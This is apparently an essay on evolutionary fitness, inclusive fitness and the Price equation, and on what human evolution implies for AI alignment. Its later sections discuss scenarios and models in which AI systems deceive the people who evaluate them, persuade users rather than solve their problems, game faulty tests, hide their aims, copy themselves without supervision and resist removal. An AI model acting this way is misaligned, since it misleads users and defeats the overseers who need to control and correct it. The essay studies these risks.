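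A relatedness of 1 means that selection favours a copy giving up its life if this lets more than one other copy live. Cells in an animal's body do roughly this when skin cells die and leave reproduction to eggs and sperm. The negative value describes a mutant that has just started to use the clone's resources for itself. When relatedness is undefined, Hamilton's rule favours neither helping nor selfishness. Copies may still live, die or help each other, and their number may change, but no allele can become more common relative to another.

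### Being everyone's ancestor

Sexual reproduction merges two lineages every time a child is born. A person has two parents, four grandparents, and 1,024 ancestors ten generations back if nobody appears in the family tree twice. Similarly, a woman could have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation if she and all her descendants have two children each. These trees soon overlap because there are not enough people to fill them.

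In *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals* (1999), the statistician Joseph Chang calculated how far back we have to go to find people who are ancestors of everyone alive. In his model, the population stays the same size, and each child's two parents are picked at random from the previous generation. In a population of n people, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive lived about log₂ n generations ago. Everyone who lived about 1.77 × log₂ n generations ago is an ancestor of either everyone alive or nobody alive. For a million people, these figures are about 20 and 35 generations. About 80% of the people in the earlier generation are ancestors of everyone alive, and the other 20% have no living descendants.

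Real people usually have children with someone who lives nearby, which slows the process. But when Chang and two colleagues added geography and limited migration in 2004, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive still lived within the last few thousand years in their model.

Counting descendants over the long run is therefore a poor way to measure fitness. If both their lines survive, a woman with two children and a woman with ten will both eventually have everyone as a descendant. The count only distinguishes lines that survived from lines that died out.

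Their genetic contributions differ much more. Take one copy of a gene in a woman who has two children. Each child has a one-half chance of inheriting it, so she leaves an average of one copy, and this average stays at one if her descendants also have two children each. A woman with four children whose descendants have two each leaves an average of two copies. After 20 generations in a population of a million, both women may be ancestors of everyone, but the second will have contributed, on average, twice as much of the gene pool.

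Many ancestors contribute nothing, because people inherit DNA in long blocks. The 22 pairs of non-sex chromosomes break and recombine at about 33 places each time a parent makes an egg or sperm. A person's DNA from ten generations back therefore comes in roughly 640 blocks, fewer than the 1,024 ancestors in that generation. If the blocks fall at random, slightly more than half of those ancestors have left the person no DNA on these chromosomes.

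Nick Barton and Alison Etheridge connected the two kinds of ancestry in *The relation between reproductive value and genetic contribution* (2011). They define an individual's reproductive value as the number of copies of each of its genes that we can expect in distant generations, given its actual tree of descendants. In their simplest model, this value settles within about ten generations, whatever the population size. The chance that one of the individual's genes survives is proportional to this value. If a gene does survive, the likely number of copies after a few tens of generations no longer depends on whose gene it was, so reproductive value alone can summarise the whole family tree.

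The couple from earlier in the report, who had two children while the average was 2.3, may become ancestors of every human being even though their expected share of the gene pool has fallen by 13%. Saying that a person "lives on" in later generations could refer to either ancestry or genetic contribution. Genetic contribution is the relevant measure for judging whether people do what selection favoured, because selection changes the gene pool.

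### Bodies that join

Parents remain two separate bodies after sexual reproduction, but some organisms merge their bodies. The star sea squirt, *Botryllus schlosseri*, lives in small colonies on rocks and docks. When two colonies touch, they join their blood vessels if they share at least one allele of a recognition gene, and otherwise reject each other. The gene has so many alleles that colonies able to fuse are usually relatives.

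Fusion makes a larger colony, which may survive better, but it also lets stem cells move through the shared blood. Cells from one partner sometimes take over the production of eggs and sperm in the whole colony. The other partner's tissue then helps feed offspring that carry none of its genes. Crediting both partners with those offspring would wrongly suggest that fusion had benefited both.

Social amoebas face a similar risk without fully fusing. Birch describes how single-celled *Dictyostelium discoideum* amoebas gather when hungry into a slug that crawls towards heat and light. The slug then becomes a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of the amoebas die to form the stalk, and the rest become spores or help to release them in a better place.

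Suppose a slug contains 50 amoebas from a clone that puts 20% of its cells into the stalk and 50 from a clone that puts in only 5%. The first clone has 40 cells left to make spores and the second has 47.5 on average, so the second clone's share rises from 50% to 54%. But the stalk has only 12.5 cells instead of the 20 it would have if both clones put in 20%. A shorter stalk may spread the spores less well, so that both clones lose something but the cheating second clone loses less.

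In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) tested whether fusion allows such cheating to evolve in the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*. They compared a strain that could fuse with other individuals to a strain that could not. Cooperation declined in every population of the fusing strain, and spore yield fell threefold on average, while cooperation stayed high in the other strain. The cause was mutants that invested less in their shared body but did well when they fused with cooperative partners.

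Because of the single-cell bottleneck, a body starts with no genetic differences between its cells, so a cheating cell has no different cells to exploit until a mutation arises. Fusion brings those differences back, so selection may still operate between the partners in a merged organism that looks like one individual from outside.

### Dividing the credit for a merger

Suppose two organisms, A and B, fuse into a single organism C, which leaves 4 descendants. A third organism, D, never fuses and leaves 2. C got 75% of its inherited content from A and 25% from B. We want to know whether B did better or worse than D.

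| Rule for sharing credit | A | B | D | B compared with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each ancestor | 4 | 4 | 2 | Better |
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | The same |
| Shares by inherited content | 3 | 1 | 2 | Worse |

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about how to count B's descendants. Giving full credit produces a total of 10 descendants when only 6 exist. This is the same kind of double counting that makes the folk definition of inclusive fitness unreliable for predicting the spread of an allele. Full credit is still reasonable if we only want to know how many living things have B among their ancestors.

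In humans, equal shares and shares by content give nearly the same result because each parent supplies half of a child's genes. The results differ more in honeybees, whose males develop from unfertilised eggs. Borgstede (2023), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, therefore gives a queen and her mate weights of 0.5 each for a daughter, but 1 and 0 for a son. If a queen has 10 daughters and 10 sons, she gets credit for 15 offspring and her mate for 5, whereas equal shares would give them 10 each.

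Counting genes is the best justification for shares by content. If B supplied a quarter of C's genes at random, each of B's genes had a one-quarter chance of getting into C. A gene that got in now has 4 copies, and one that didn't has none. The average is one copy, the same as B's score in the table. Following a single gene requires no division of credit, because each copy of it came from one earlier copy.

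However, the share of C that came from A or B can differ from how much each influenced C's success. B's quarter may include the one gene that let C survive a drought, while A's three-quarters made little difference. Hamilton counted help by crediting individuals with what they cause, so someone following his approach might ask how many descendants A and B would have left if they had stayed apart. If A would have left 2 and B would have left 1, the merger produced one extra descendant, which neither could have produced alone. The same difficulty arose with the two animals that gained a bonus only when both helped.

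In 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a gain. We imagine A and B arriving in each possible order and average what each one adds. B adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, because it then raises the total from 2 to 4, so its share is 1.5. A adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 2.5. B now does worse than D, but better than it would have done without the merger. If we count by inherited content instead, B gained nothing, since it would have had one descendant either way.

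### The Price equation with any pattern of links

The usual form of the Price equation requires each descendant to have exactly one ancestor, although *Price's equation made clear* explains that biologists can extend it to sexual reproduction. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009) removed that requirement in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*. Their version allows a descendant to be linked to any number of ancestors, including none, and includes the usual equation as a special case.

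Their equation keeps the selection and transmission terms, now calculated from the links, and adds a third term. This term corrects for the excess weight that counting by links gives to descendants with more links than others.

In the example of A, B and D, suppose that B scores 1 for some trait and that A and D score 0, so the ancestors' average is 1/3. C's four descendants each score 0.25, because a quarter of C came from B, and D's two descendants score 0. The descendants' average is therefore 1/6, and the change is −0.167. The table divides that change into its parts under each rule, after adjusting for average fitness.

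| Rule | Selection | Transmission | Correction for uneven links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | +0.067 | −0.200 | −0.033 | −0.167 |
| Equal shares | 0 | −0.167 | 0 | −0.167 |
| Shares by inherited content | −0.167 | 0 | 0 | −0.167 |

With full credit, C's descendants account for 8 of the 10 links although they are only 4 of the 6 descendants, and the correction removes this excess. The other two rules need no correction because every descendant's shares add up to 1. The total is right in every row, but selection seems to favour B's trait under full credit, have no effect on it under equal shares, and oppose it when we share credit by content. When a change of rule alters the selection term, the other two terms together change by the same amount in the opposite direction.

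So we cannot use the equation to decide which links to draw or how much weight to give each. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, says that a descendant of several ancestors can count fractionally towards each, and that the assignment of descendants to ancestors can be entirely arbitrary. If we assigned D's descendants to B, the equation would still balance, and the error would appear as a large difference between ancestors and their supposed descendants.

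Records of human families have many missing links, but these are easier to deal with. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* explains that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's method allows for migration. The usual equation does not, because an immigrant has no ancestor in the earlier population. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) treats a child with one parent inside the population and one outside it as partly accounted for and partly orphaned.

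Borgstede allows both the links between the two populations and membership in them to be matters of degree. The Price equation then applies to culture, where two people may influence each other and so be each other's ancestor and descendant. It also applies to evaporation, because fast-moving particles are more likely to escape from a liquid. High energy therefore goes with low "fitness" in the liquid, and the average energy of what remains falls. Borgstede calls this a genuine selection process. Nobody thinks that cooling water has adapted, so if Borgstede is right, fitting the Price equation is a very weak test of whether something resembles biological evolution.

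### Minds that copy and recombine

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect minds that run on computers to reproduce very differently from people. Software is easy to copy exactly if hardware is available, and the copy is mature from the start. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A mind that doubled its numbers every day would have more than a million copies after 20 days.

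This would be an enormous success if measured by the number of copies, but it might not add a single person. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Janzen's question about dandelions is similar, but more is at stake here because each copy might be able to suffer. Shulman and Bostrom also expect owners to delete old minds frequently and run newer editions on the same hardware. Counting copies would make the population look successful even if most of its members existed for only a few hours.

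The relatedness of the copies would depend on which other minds were present, as with aspens. If a million exact copies competed for hardware with other kinds of mind, their relatedness would be 1, and selection would favour any copy that shut itself down to let two others run. If they were the only minds, relatedness would be undefined. A single copy that altered itself to take more than its share would be like the mutant stem.

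In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagines a more extreme case, recombination, in which uploads (human minds transferred to computers) might hire specialised modules to do parts of their thinking, such as arithmetic or language. He worries that competition could eventually leave collections of efficient modules with none of the experiences that make human life worth having.

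Suppose an upload keeps 60% of its own content and replaces the rest with modules from four other minds, each supplying 10%. Under full credit, each of the five minds has one descendant, whereas counting by inherited content gives the original mind 0.6 of a descendant and each of the others 0.1. If the upload then replaces a tenth of its content in each of 20 further rounds, only about 12% of the content it had after the first replacement will remain. An unbroken line of descent still connects the original person to the final system, just as one connects each of us to an ancestor who left us no DNA. Anyone who says that humanity would survive in such a form needs to decide whether unbroken descent is enough for survival.

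### Eigenism and the value of another copy

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a rule for how much an AI system should care about its copies, forks and updated versions. A fork is a copy that goes on to have its own history. In his view, identity is a matter of degree, and an agent should add up the wellbeing of all beings after weighting each by how much of the agent's own pattern it carries. He writes this as

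S = Σ c × w

where w is a being's wellbeing and c is its connectedness to the agent's pattern. In the version he develops most fully, beings that carry the same information share the credit for it by Shapley's method. If the pattern consists of independent pieces, a being's connectedness is

c = (1/H) × Σ h/n

H is the total amount of information in the pattern. The sum covers every piece the being carries. For each piece, h is the amount of information in it and n is the number of beings that carry it.

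Suppose a pattern contains 100 units of information and only one system carries it, so that system's connectedness is 1. If the system makes 999 exact copies of itself, each of the thousand has a connectedness of 0.001, and the total is still 1. If every copy has a wellbeing of 10, S is 10 both before and after the copying. Deleting 999 of the thousand leaves S at 10. Hendrycks compares this to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which leaves the play intact.

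The result changes once the copies diverge. Suppose each of two forks forgets a different 20 of the original pattern's 100 units. They still share 60 units, and each has 20 that the other lacks, so each fork's connectedness to the original is (60/2 + 20) / 100 = 0.5. Deleting one fork leaves the other with 80 units, so the total falls from 1 to 0.8. The loss may be greater when the survivor is compared with the deleted fork's own pattern. If the deleted fork had gained 20 units of new memories, its pattern again contained 100 units, of which the survivor has only 60. Hendrycks infers that deletion matters little just after a fork and becomes more serious as the branches accumulate separate histories.

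This gives a clear answer where Janzen's approach had trouble, because it doesn't need to identify when one individual becomes two. But the answer depends on the decision to divide credit. Hendrycks says that this penalty for redundancy is not essential to eigenism and that better measures of connectedness may exist. If every exact copy had a connectedness of 1, a thousand copies with a wellbeing of 10 each would give S a value of 10,000, and deleting 999 of them would destroy nearly all of it. Shulman and Bostrom take the possibility of such a large loss seriously. They suggest that large numbers of short digital lives might be a serious harm, or might give those minds a strong claim to the resources they would need to live longer.

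#### How eigenism differs from inclusive fitness

Hendrycks presents eigenism as a generalisation of kin selection, in which organisms make sacrifices for those who share their genes. Both do give little weight to what everyone shares, Hamilton by measuring relatedness against the population average and Hendrycks by dividing the credit among everyone who has it.

Inclusive fitness and eigenism treat additional copies in opposite ways. A full sibling's relatedness is one-half whether a person has one sibling or ten, so if ten siblings each have an extra child, they add ten times as much to the person's inclusive fitness as one sibling would. An identical copy in a mixed population has a relatedness of 1, so selection favours sacrificing one copy to create two. An eigenist gains nothing from that exchange unless the copies are better off, because the same total credit is divided among more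 copies.

Hendrycks's pattern also differs from Hamilton's because it includes shared memories, habits and projects. Hendrycks roughly estimates that, for a typical person, 0.577 of the pattern is in the person, 0.093 in a spouse, 0.085 in an only child and 0.018 in a sibling. By Hamilton's measure, a child and a full sibling both have a relatedness of one-half, and an unrelated spouse has zero. Hendrycks describes his figures as illustrative and some of the inputs as informed guesses.

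He also defines a "generalized fitness maximizer", which would try to maximise the total of c over all beings and all future time, without regard to their wellbeing. Despite the name, this total differs from fitness, because a pattern with one intact copy scores the same at any moment as a pattern with a million. Extra copies help only by making the pattern less likely to be lost.

Suppose each server has a 10% chance of failing in any year and nobody replaces failed servers. A pattern on one server has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. With copies on ten servers that fail independently, it has a 99% chance. The expected number of surviving copies after ten years rises tenfold, from 0.35 to 3.5, while the expected value of Hendrycks's measure less than triples, from 0.35 to 0.99. Using a hundred servers would multiply the expected number of surviving copies by ten again but add almost nothing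 to the measure.

Hendrycks's measure is therefore closer to the persistence of a type than to reproductive success. This matters for his claim that eigenist agents can survive competition because they avoid wasting help on free riders but still cooperate with those who share their pattern. That may protect them from exploitation. But if hardware is scarce, a rival that copies itself as often as possible will occupy more of it than an agent that stops once its pattern is safe. The rival's share of the population would grow for the same reason that an allele's does. Hendrycks's formula gives an eigenist reason to respond once it notices the threat to its pattern, but by then it might have little hardware left.

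### Families of AI models

People already copy, alter and merge AI models, though whether any model has interests of its own is a separate question. A trained language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights. Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further for a narrower purpose, which produces a new file with slightly different weights. They can also merge two or more models, often by averaging their weights.

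Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They used descriptions of the models to build family trees and compare relatives. Models from the same family resembled each other, as expected if descendants inherit traits. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its descendant. Ordinary asexual reproduction with random mutations would make siblings less alike than parent and child, because both siblings have had a chance to change. The researchers attribute the difference to mutations in models being fast and directed. When developers all want similar changes, sibling models change in similar ways.

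Like an aspen, a model family can succeed in more than one way. One file might run on a million servers and have no fine-tuned descendants, while another has 20 descendants that hardly anyone uses. Godfrey-Smith's test suggests counting files as the individuals. Every running instance starts from the file, so a change to the file reaches all of them, much as a mutation in a fertilised egg reaches every cell. A single conversation usually does not change the file. Godfrey-Smith calls reproduction "scaffolded" when it depends on machinery outside the thing being copied, as a virus depends on its host's cells. Models similarly depend on people and computers to copy them.

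Merging makes credit harder to assign for models than for living things. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in a base model, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.540 in model A and lowers it to 0.460 in model B. Merging the two with three-quarters of the influence from A and one-quarter from B gives 0.75 × 0.540 + 0.25 × 0.460 = 0.520. Almost all of that 0.520 was already in the base model, which would get no credit if A received 75% and B 25%. Differences from the base are more informative than raw weights. Comparing raw weights would make every member of the family look nearly identical, which repeats Washburn's mistake about human genes.

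If the merger gives A and B equal influence, the weight returns to 0.500, the grandparent's value. It then shows no trace of either parent, although a rule of equal shares would give each of them half of the credit. Averaging leaves no separate copies to follow, whereas each copy of a gene in a child came from one parent, so we can follow it even if its effects are invisible.

Developers could compare abilities instead. They might find that the merged model has kept 90% of A's advantage over the base model in programming and 40% of B's advantage in translation. These percentages do not have to add up to 100, because a model can keep one skill without losing the other. A merged model could even keep everything that distinguished each parent, so that both survived completely in a single descendant.

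## What the human case shows about trained AI systems

The argument from human evolution to AI has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured, at least roughly, whatever raised inclusive fitness.
2. It produced people who pursue food, sex, status and their children's welfare, and hardly ever fitness itself.
3. Developers train AI systems in a similar way, by repeatedly adjusting them to score better on some measure X.
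4. Training an AI system on X may therefore produce one that pursues something other than X.

The evidence on selection and human motives mostly supports the two statements about evolution. The comparison with AI training is more doubtful, and the "may" in the conclusion could mean anything from a remote possibility to near-certainty.

### How strong a claim the human case supports

To avoid vagueness, a commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* separates weaker claims about the human case from stronger ones. The weakest is that a system trained on X will not necessarily want X. One clear example is enough to support this claim, and the human case provides one. The commenter finds the example most useful against people who think misalignment is impossible in reinforcement learning.

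Cannell objects that evolution can succeed even if every brain is somewhat misaligned, since selection depends on some individuals failing. This is less reassuring for AI, because all running copies of a model have the same weights and therefore share any flaw.

The human case counts against the much bolder claim that a system trained on X can never want X, because at least a few people do set out to spread their genes. But a system that wants X may not be what developers need. If they reward a system whenever a share price rises, it might come to want a high share price or the reward signal itself. The commenter suspects that we would not want an AI system to pursue any X simple enough to serve as a reward.

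People disagree most about how often training fails badly. The commenter asks how likely a system trained on X is to fail catastrophically at achieving X if its developers take no special precautions, and guesses that Soares would say about 90%. The commenter's own estimate is about 50% for the kind of learning algorithm they expect developers to use, and they refuse to give one figure for all algorithms.

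Human evolution is a single case, so it is weak evidence about how often alignment fails. Suppose we start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Counting humans as one success then lowers the expected failure rate from 50% to 33%, and counting them as one failure raises it to 67%. Even these modest changes assume that AI training and human evolution belong to the same class of processes, and that someone would have been here to record a failure.

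Including other species would enlarge the sample. Some alignment researchers think evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours. If so, a mismatch may do little harm until a creature can remake its surroundings, which is what people worry advanced AI systems will do.

### Whether a near match is good enough

Suppose an AI system ends up with the goal Y, which is different from X but usually goes with it. Cannell's case for human success suggests that the system will still achieve plenty of X. The commenter replies that this depends on X, Y and the algorithm, and often fails because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once someone optimizes hard for it.

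For example, an assistant that cares only about its users' ratings could spend each hour either solving their problems, which raises its ratings by 1 point, or persuading them that it has solved them, which raises its ratings by k points. As long as k is below 1, it solves problems all day, just as an assistant that cared about its users would. Once it becomes persuasive enough for k to exceed 1, it stops solving problems. Its motive is the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted the change from its good behaviour when k was 0.9.

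The commenter expects more capable systems to have more room for this, because they can invent technologies and reach situations unlike any in training. Cannell points to humanity's success so far in reply. In his view, the AI equivalent is a slightly misaligned system that greatly increases what people value. By his low standard, though, a future in which AI systems left only a few million people alive would also be a partial success.

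Another commenter expects natural selection to correct low fertility, but points out that nothing comparable automatically pulls an AI system back towards human ethics. Cannell replies that ideas and technologies also compete and spread, and that the people who build AI have values shaped by millennia of cultural evolution. Those values may influence what developers try to build, but they don't guarantee that the developers succeed.

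### If an AI system valued goodness as people value fitness

Soares argues that if an AI system's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. People's love for their children looks close to caring about fitness, but Soares thinks that aims that look similar in ordinary conditions usually differ widely at the extremes, and that a powerful system will go to extremes.

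Whether a little concern for people would be enough depends partly on the form it takes. Suppose an AI system gives 1% of its concern to human welfare and 99% to something else, and resources serve both aims equally well. If the value of each aim rises in direct proportion to the resources spent on it, the system will spend everything on the other aim. Now suppose instead that each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before, so that the system maximises

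0.01 × ln(h) + 0.99 × ln(1 − h)

where h is the share of resources that goes to people. The best choice is then h = 0.01. One per cent of a galaxy's resources would be far more than people have now. Soares does not expect AI systems to hand over any significant share by default, though he states this view without defending it there.

Soares considers two replies. One is that evolution cannot want anything, so humans cannot have failed it. He agrees but does not find this reassuring, because an AI system might likewise conclude that people's muddled and conflicting wishes do not amount to clear goals.

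The other reply is that real AI systems will face constraints that an unlimited optimiser in an empty universe would not. Their minds will be finite, so they will have to work through smaller goals that may resemble ours. They will also live among other intelligent creatures that treat them according to how trustworthy they seem. On this view, similar pressures gave humans kindness, fairness and honesty, and developers may be able to instil at least those traits, even if they cannot convey everything people value. Soares calls this wishful thinking about where human kindness comes from, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

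He also says human values are far more complex and fragile than fitness, and so harder to pass on. Cannell disagrees. He regards human values as a stand-in for fitness, and doubts that fitting an AI system to them is much harder than what evolution did. He suggests copying the mechanisms behind human empathy, or aiming for something simpler, such as increasing people's power to achieve their own goals. Neither writer tests these predictions on a trained system.

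### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Cannell and the commenter disagree about whether evolution counts as reinforcement learning, but both accept that it is a very unusual way to learn. Evolution makes roughly one small change every 20 years, whereas developers may update a model every second. Both also agree that the learning a brain does during its lifetime is much closer to AI training.

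The alignment researcher Pope (2023) bases the argument of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* on this difference. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden, broad jump in an AI system's abilities, at which point the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. People who expect one often cite how suddenly humans became powerful.

Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. Without culture, an animal's learning disappears when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain updates itself twice a second, one person goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Pope calculates that even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

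AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model and keep the result, so they don't throw away learning on this scale. Pope says that to repeat evolution's pattern, they would have to create a separate learner whose own objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more computing power than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. He adds that researchers who tried two-level training methods found they could remove nearly all the computation from the inner level with little loss of performance.

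Pope applies the same reasoning to motives. Each brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so a hunter-gatherer on the savannah and a city-dweller with access to contraception and chocolate come from two different training runs. An AI model that misbehaves after release, by contrast, is the product of a single run and is facing new situations. Pope concludes that the change in human behaviour is no evidence about such a model.

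Modern life is arguably a poor test of what evolution trained, but there is still a mismatch between what the human brain rewards and inclusive fitness. Selection shaped the genes that build the brain's reward circuits, and those circuits reward sugar and companionship, not inclusive fitness. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer who chooses a poor reward. The human case is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to choose a good reward than about whether a system trained on a good one will learn the wrong thing from it.

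#### Whether a known cause makes the example irrelevant

In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz (2023) thinks Pope demands too close a parallel between human evolution and AI training. He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would take that as a reason to worry less about AI, so what actually happened must be some reason to worry more. He is also not much reassured by the idea that each brain is a fresh training run, because it implies that a system's values depend heavily on its data and training conditions, and developers keep changing both.

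In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope reads Soares as thinking that the human jump would have been very unlikely unless learning systems in general tend to make such jumps. Pope thinks evolution's wastefulness made the jump almost certain either way, in which case observing it tells us nothing about other learning systems.

Suppose the general tendency, if real, would have made the human jump certain, and someone starts out 50% confident that it is real. The jump should raise their confidence to 95% if it had only a 5% chance of happening without the tendency, but only to 53% if it had a 90% chance. So the strength of the human example as evidence depends on how sure we are of Pope's explanation.

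Other alignment researchers doubt that explanation. Animals pass on much more than genes, for instance through teaching, imitation, conditions in the womb and structures such as beaver dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do so, which suggests a substantial capacity for imitation. If animals have long had a way around the genetic bottleneck, it is unclear why only humans' capabilities grew so quickly.

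One alternative is that the decisive change came when ideas began to evolve as well as genes. Once each person who held an idea passed it to more than one other person on average, ideas could spread and improve much faster than genes, and this process led to the use of fire, language and trade. Defenders of Pope can reply that imitation teaches how to do something but not why it works, and that beavers do not improve their dams from one generation to the next. Without knowing exactly what caused the jump in human abilities, nobody can be sure that AI development lacks the same cause. This uncertainty mostly concerns how suddenly abilities may grow, and has less bearing on what goals AI systems will have.

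### Whether trained systems pursue reward

If lifetime learning is the better comparison, it matters whether a trained system pursues reward itself or the things that brought reward during training. People seem to do some of both. One commenter on Cannell's essay describes civilisation as a history of increasingly effective ways to stimulate pleasure. But most parents would presumably refuse a drug that made them blissful and indifferent to their children.

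Researchers trained an AI program to play a simple video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran to the right-hand end anyway. The commenter who graded the claims cites this result as evidence that a trained system can score terribly on its own reward in new conditions. People who understand inclusive fitness perfectly well still do not pursue it, so the human case is harder to dismiss than CoinRun, where a sceptic might say the program was too simple to understand the goal.

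Like Barnett's imagined god, AI developers can select among motives only through the behaviour those motives cause. Suppose they train a system on 1,000 programming tasks and score its work with automated tests. The system can write a correct program for every task. But in one version of the training, 20 of the tests are faulty and accept only a broken shortcut.

| What the system aims for | Score with sound tests | Score with 20 faulty tests | What it does when nobody checks |
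|---|---|---|---|
| Code that works | 1,000 | 980 | Writes working code |
| Passing the tests | 1,000 | 1,000 | Has no reason to make the code work |
| Pleasing whoever checks | 1,000 | 1,000 | Has no reason to make the code work |

When the tests are sound, the scores don't favour one aim over another, so which aim emerges depends on other things, such as what the model learned earlier and which aim is easier to learn. Faulty tests, however, favour the wrong aims. Even the 2% difference can matter, since alleles spread through whole populations on advantages of that size.

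Pope is fairly optimistic about such cases. He expects that training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations, and he thinks a model's values come far more from its data than from its design. In 2023 he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, predicted that no advance would seriously undermine any of the techniques, and proposed testing them in pairs to check. Mowshowitz accepts that such compatibility is mildly good news. But the methods on both lists came from systems of similar ability, and he worries that the techniques will fail on much more capable ones.

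### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolution is more than an analogy for AI, because natural selection will act directly on AI systems. They meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, developers copy features of successful systems into later ones, and some systems spread more than others. Competition would push companies and governments to adopt the most effective systems and give them more autonomy. Since selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

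In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's principles but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding satisfies them too, and it has produced many gentle, obedient dogs, because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. The result depends on who selects and what they select for. AI developers choose which systems to copy, often design changes deliberately, and borrow ideas from one another's products. These practices make AI development less like evolution in the wild.

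Commercial competition does not always reward danger. Airlines compete partly on safety, and both flying and nuclear power became safer over several decades. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its designers don't understand well how it works. They answer that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes. This is only partly reassuring because, as they note, breeding sometimes made potatoes poisonous.

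They also stress that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed them for lethality, as people bred fighting dogs. And if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, they would have gone feral, like escaped farm animals, and the two philosophers would share Hendrycks's fears.

A clever system might also work out what its developers want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish. They argue that natural selection could make it selfish only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. But developers can only select against faults they notice, and a system that conceals a fault may do better than one that shows it.

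#### A model of AI systems that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models AI programs that design their own successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power humans give its successors. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, so no line of descent returns to an earlier design.

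In this model, fitness would fall forever if every program designed only one successor and each was worse than the last. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the designs can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the program and only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve each advance even if later designs are worse.

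Harris then supposes that humans reward programs partly for real ability and partly for deceiving the people who evaluate them. If the two contributions add up, and the conditions above hold, both ability and deception approach their maximum. For example, if honest programs receive 2 units of computing power, equally able deceptive programs receive 2.2, and each kind produces only its own kind, the deceptive programs would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 96 generations.

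The result depends on the assumption that deceiving people does not make a program worse at its work. If a program gained 0.2 units by deceiving people but lost 0.3 by doing its work less well, deceptive programs would decline. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, changes in how they or humans respond to each other, and the merging or reuse of code, although developers already merge models. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by fooling a human judge, though he acknowledges that they might still exploit weaknesses in the tests.

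He also distinguishes a program's fitness from its usefulness. Fitness depends on what humans reward, so the programs' average usefulness may settle at a low level even if nearly all of them reach the highest possible fitness. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, high fitness in almost all the others would not make the population safe.

### Why lasting AI systems may not be obedient ones

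An AI system can be good at persisting without doing what its makers wanted. Grace's persistence claim therefore gives limited support to the hope that AI systems will do what their training favoured, even if humans turn out to be very good at continuing to exist and this is what selection favoured.

In the earlier model, a type's yearly growth factor is the share of its members that survive plus the number of new copies each one leaves. Suppose users switch off half of all copies of an obedient system each year, because those copies have finished their work, and make 0.6 new copies for each one they started with. Its numbers grow by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Users make only 0.3 new copies for each copy of a less useful system, but it is so hard to remove that 90% survive, which gives a factor of 1.2. If both start out equally common, the less useful system will be nearly six times as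 common as the obedient one after 20 years.

Obedience helps an AI system persist only while people control which systems are copied and can tell which ones obey. A system that can copy itself or mislead people can spread without being useful. As one of Cannell's commenters observes, people presumably do not want fitter AI systems to replace them, even if evolutionary pressure favors that outcome.

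A program can also do everything its makers wanted without persisting, for example by completing one task and then deleting itself as they intended.
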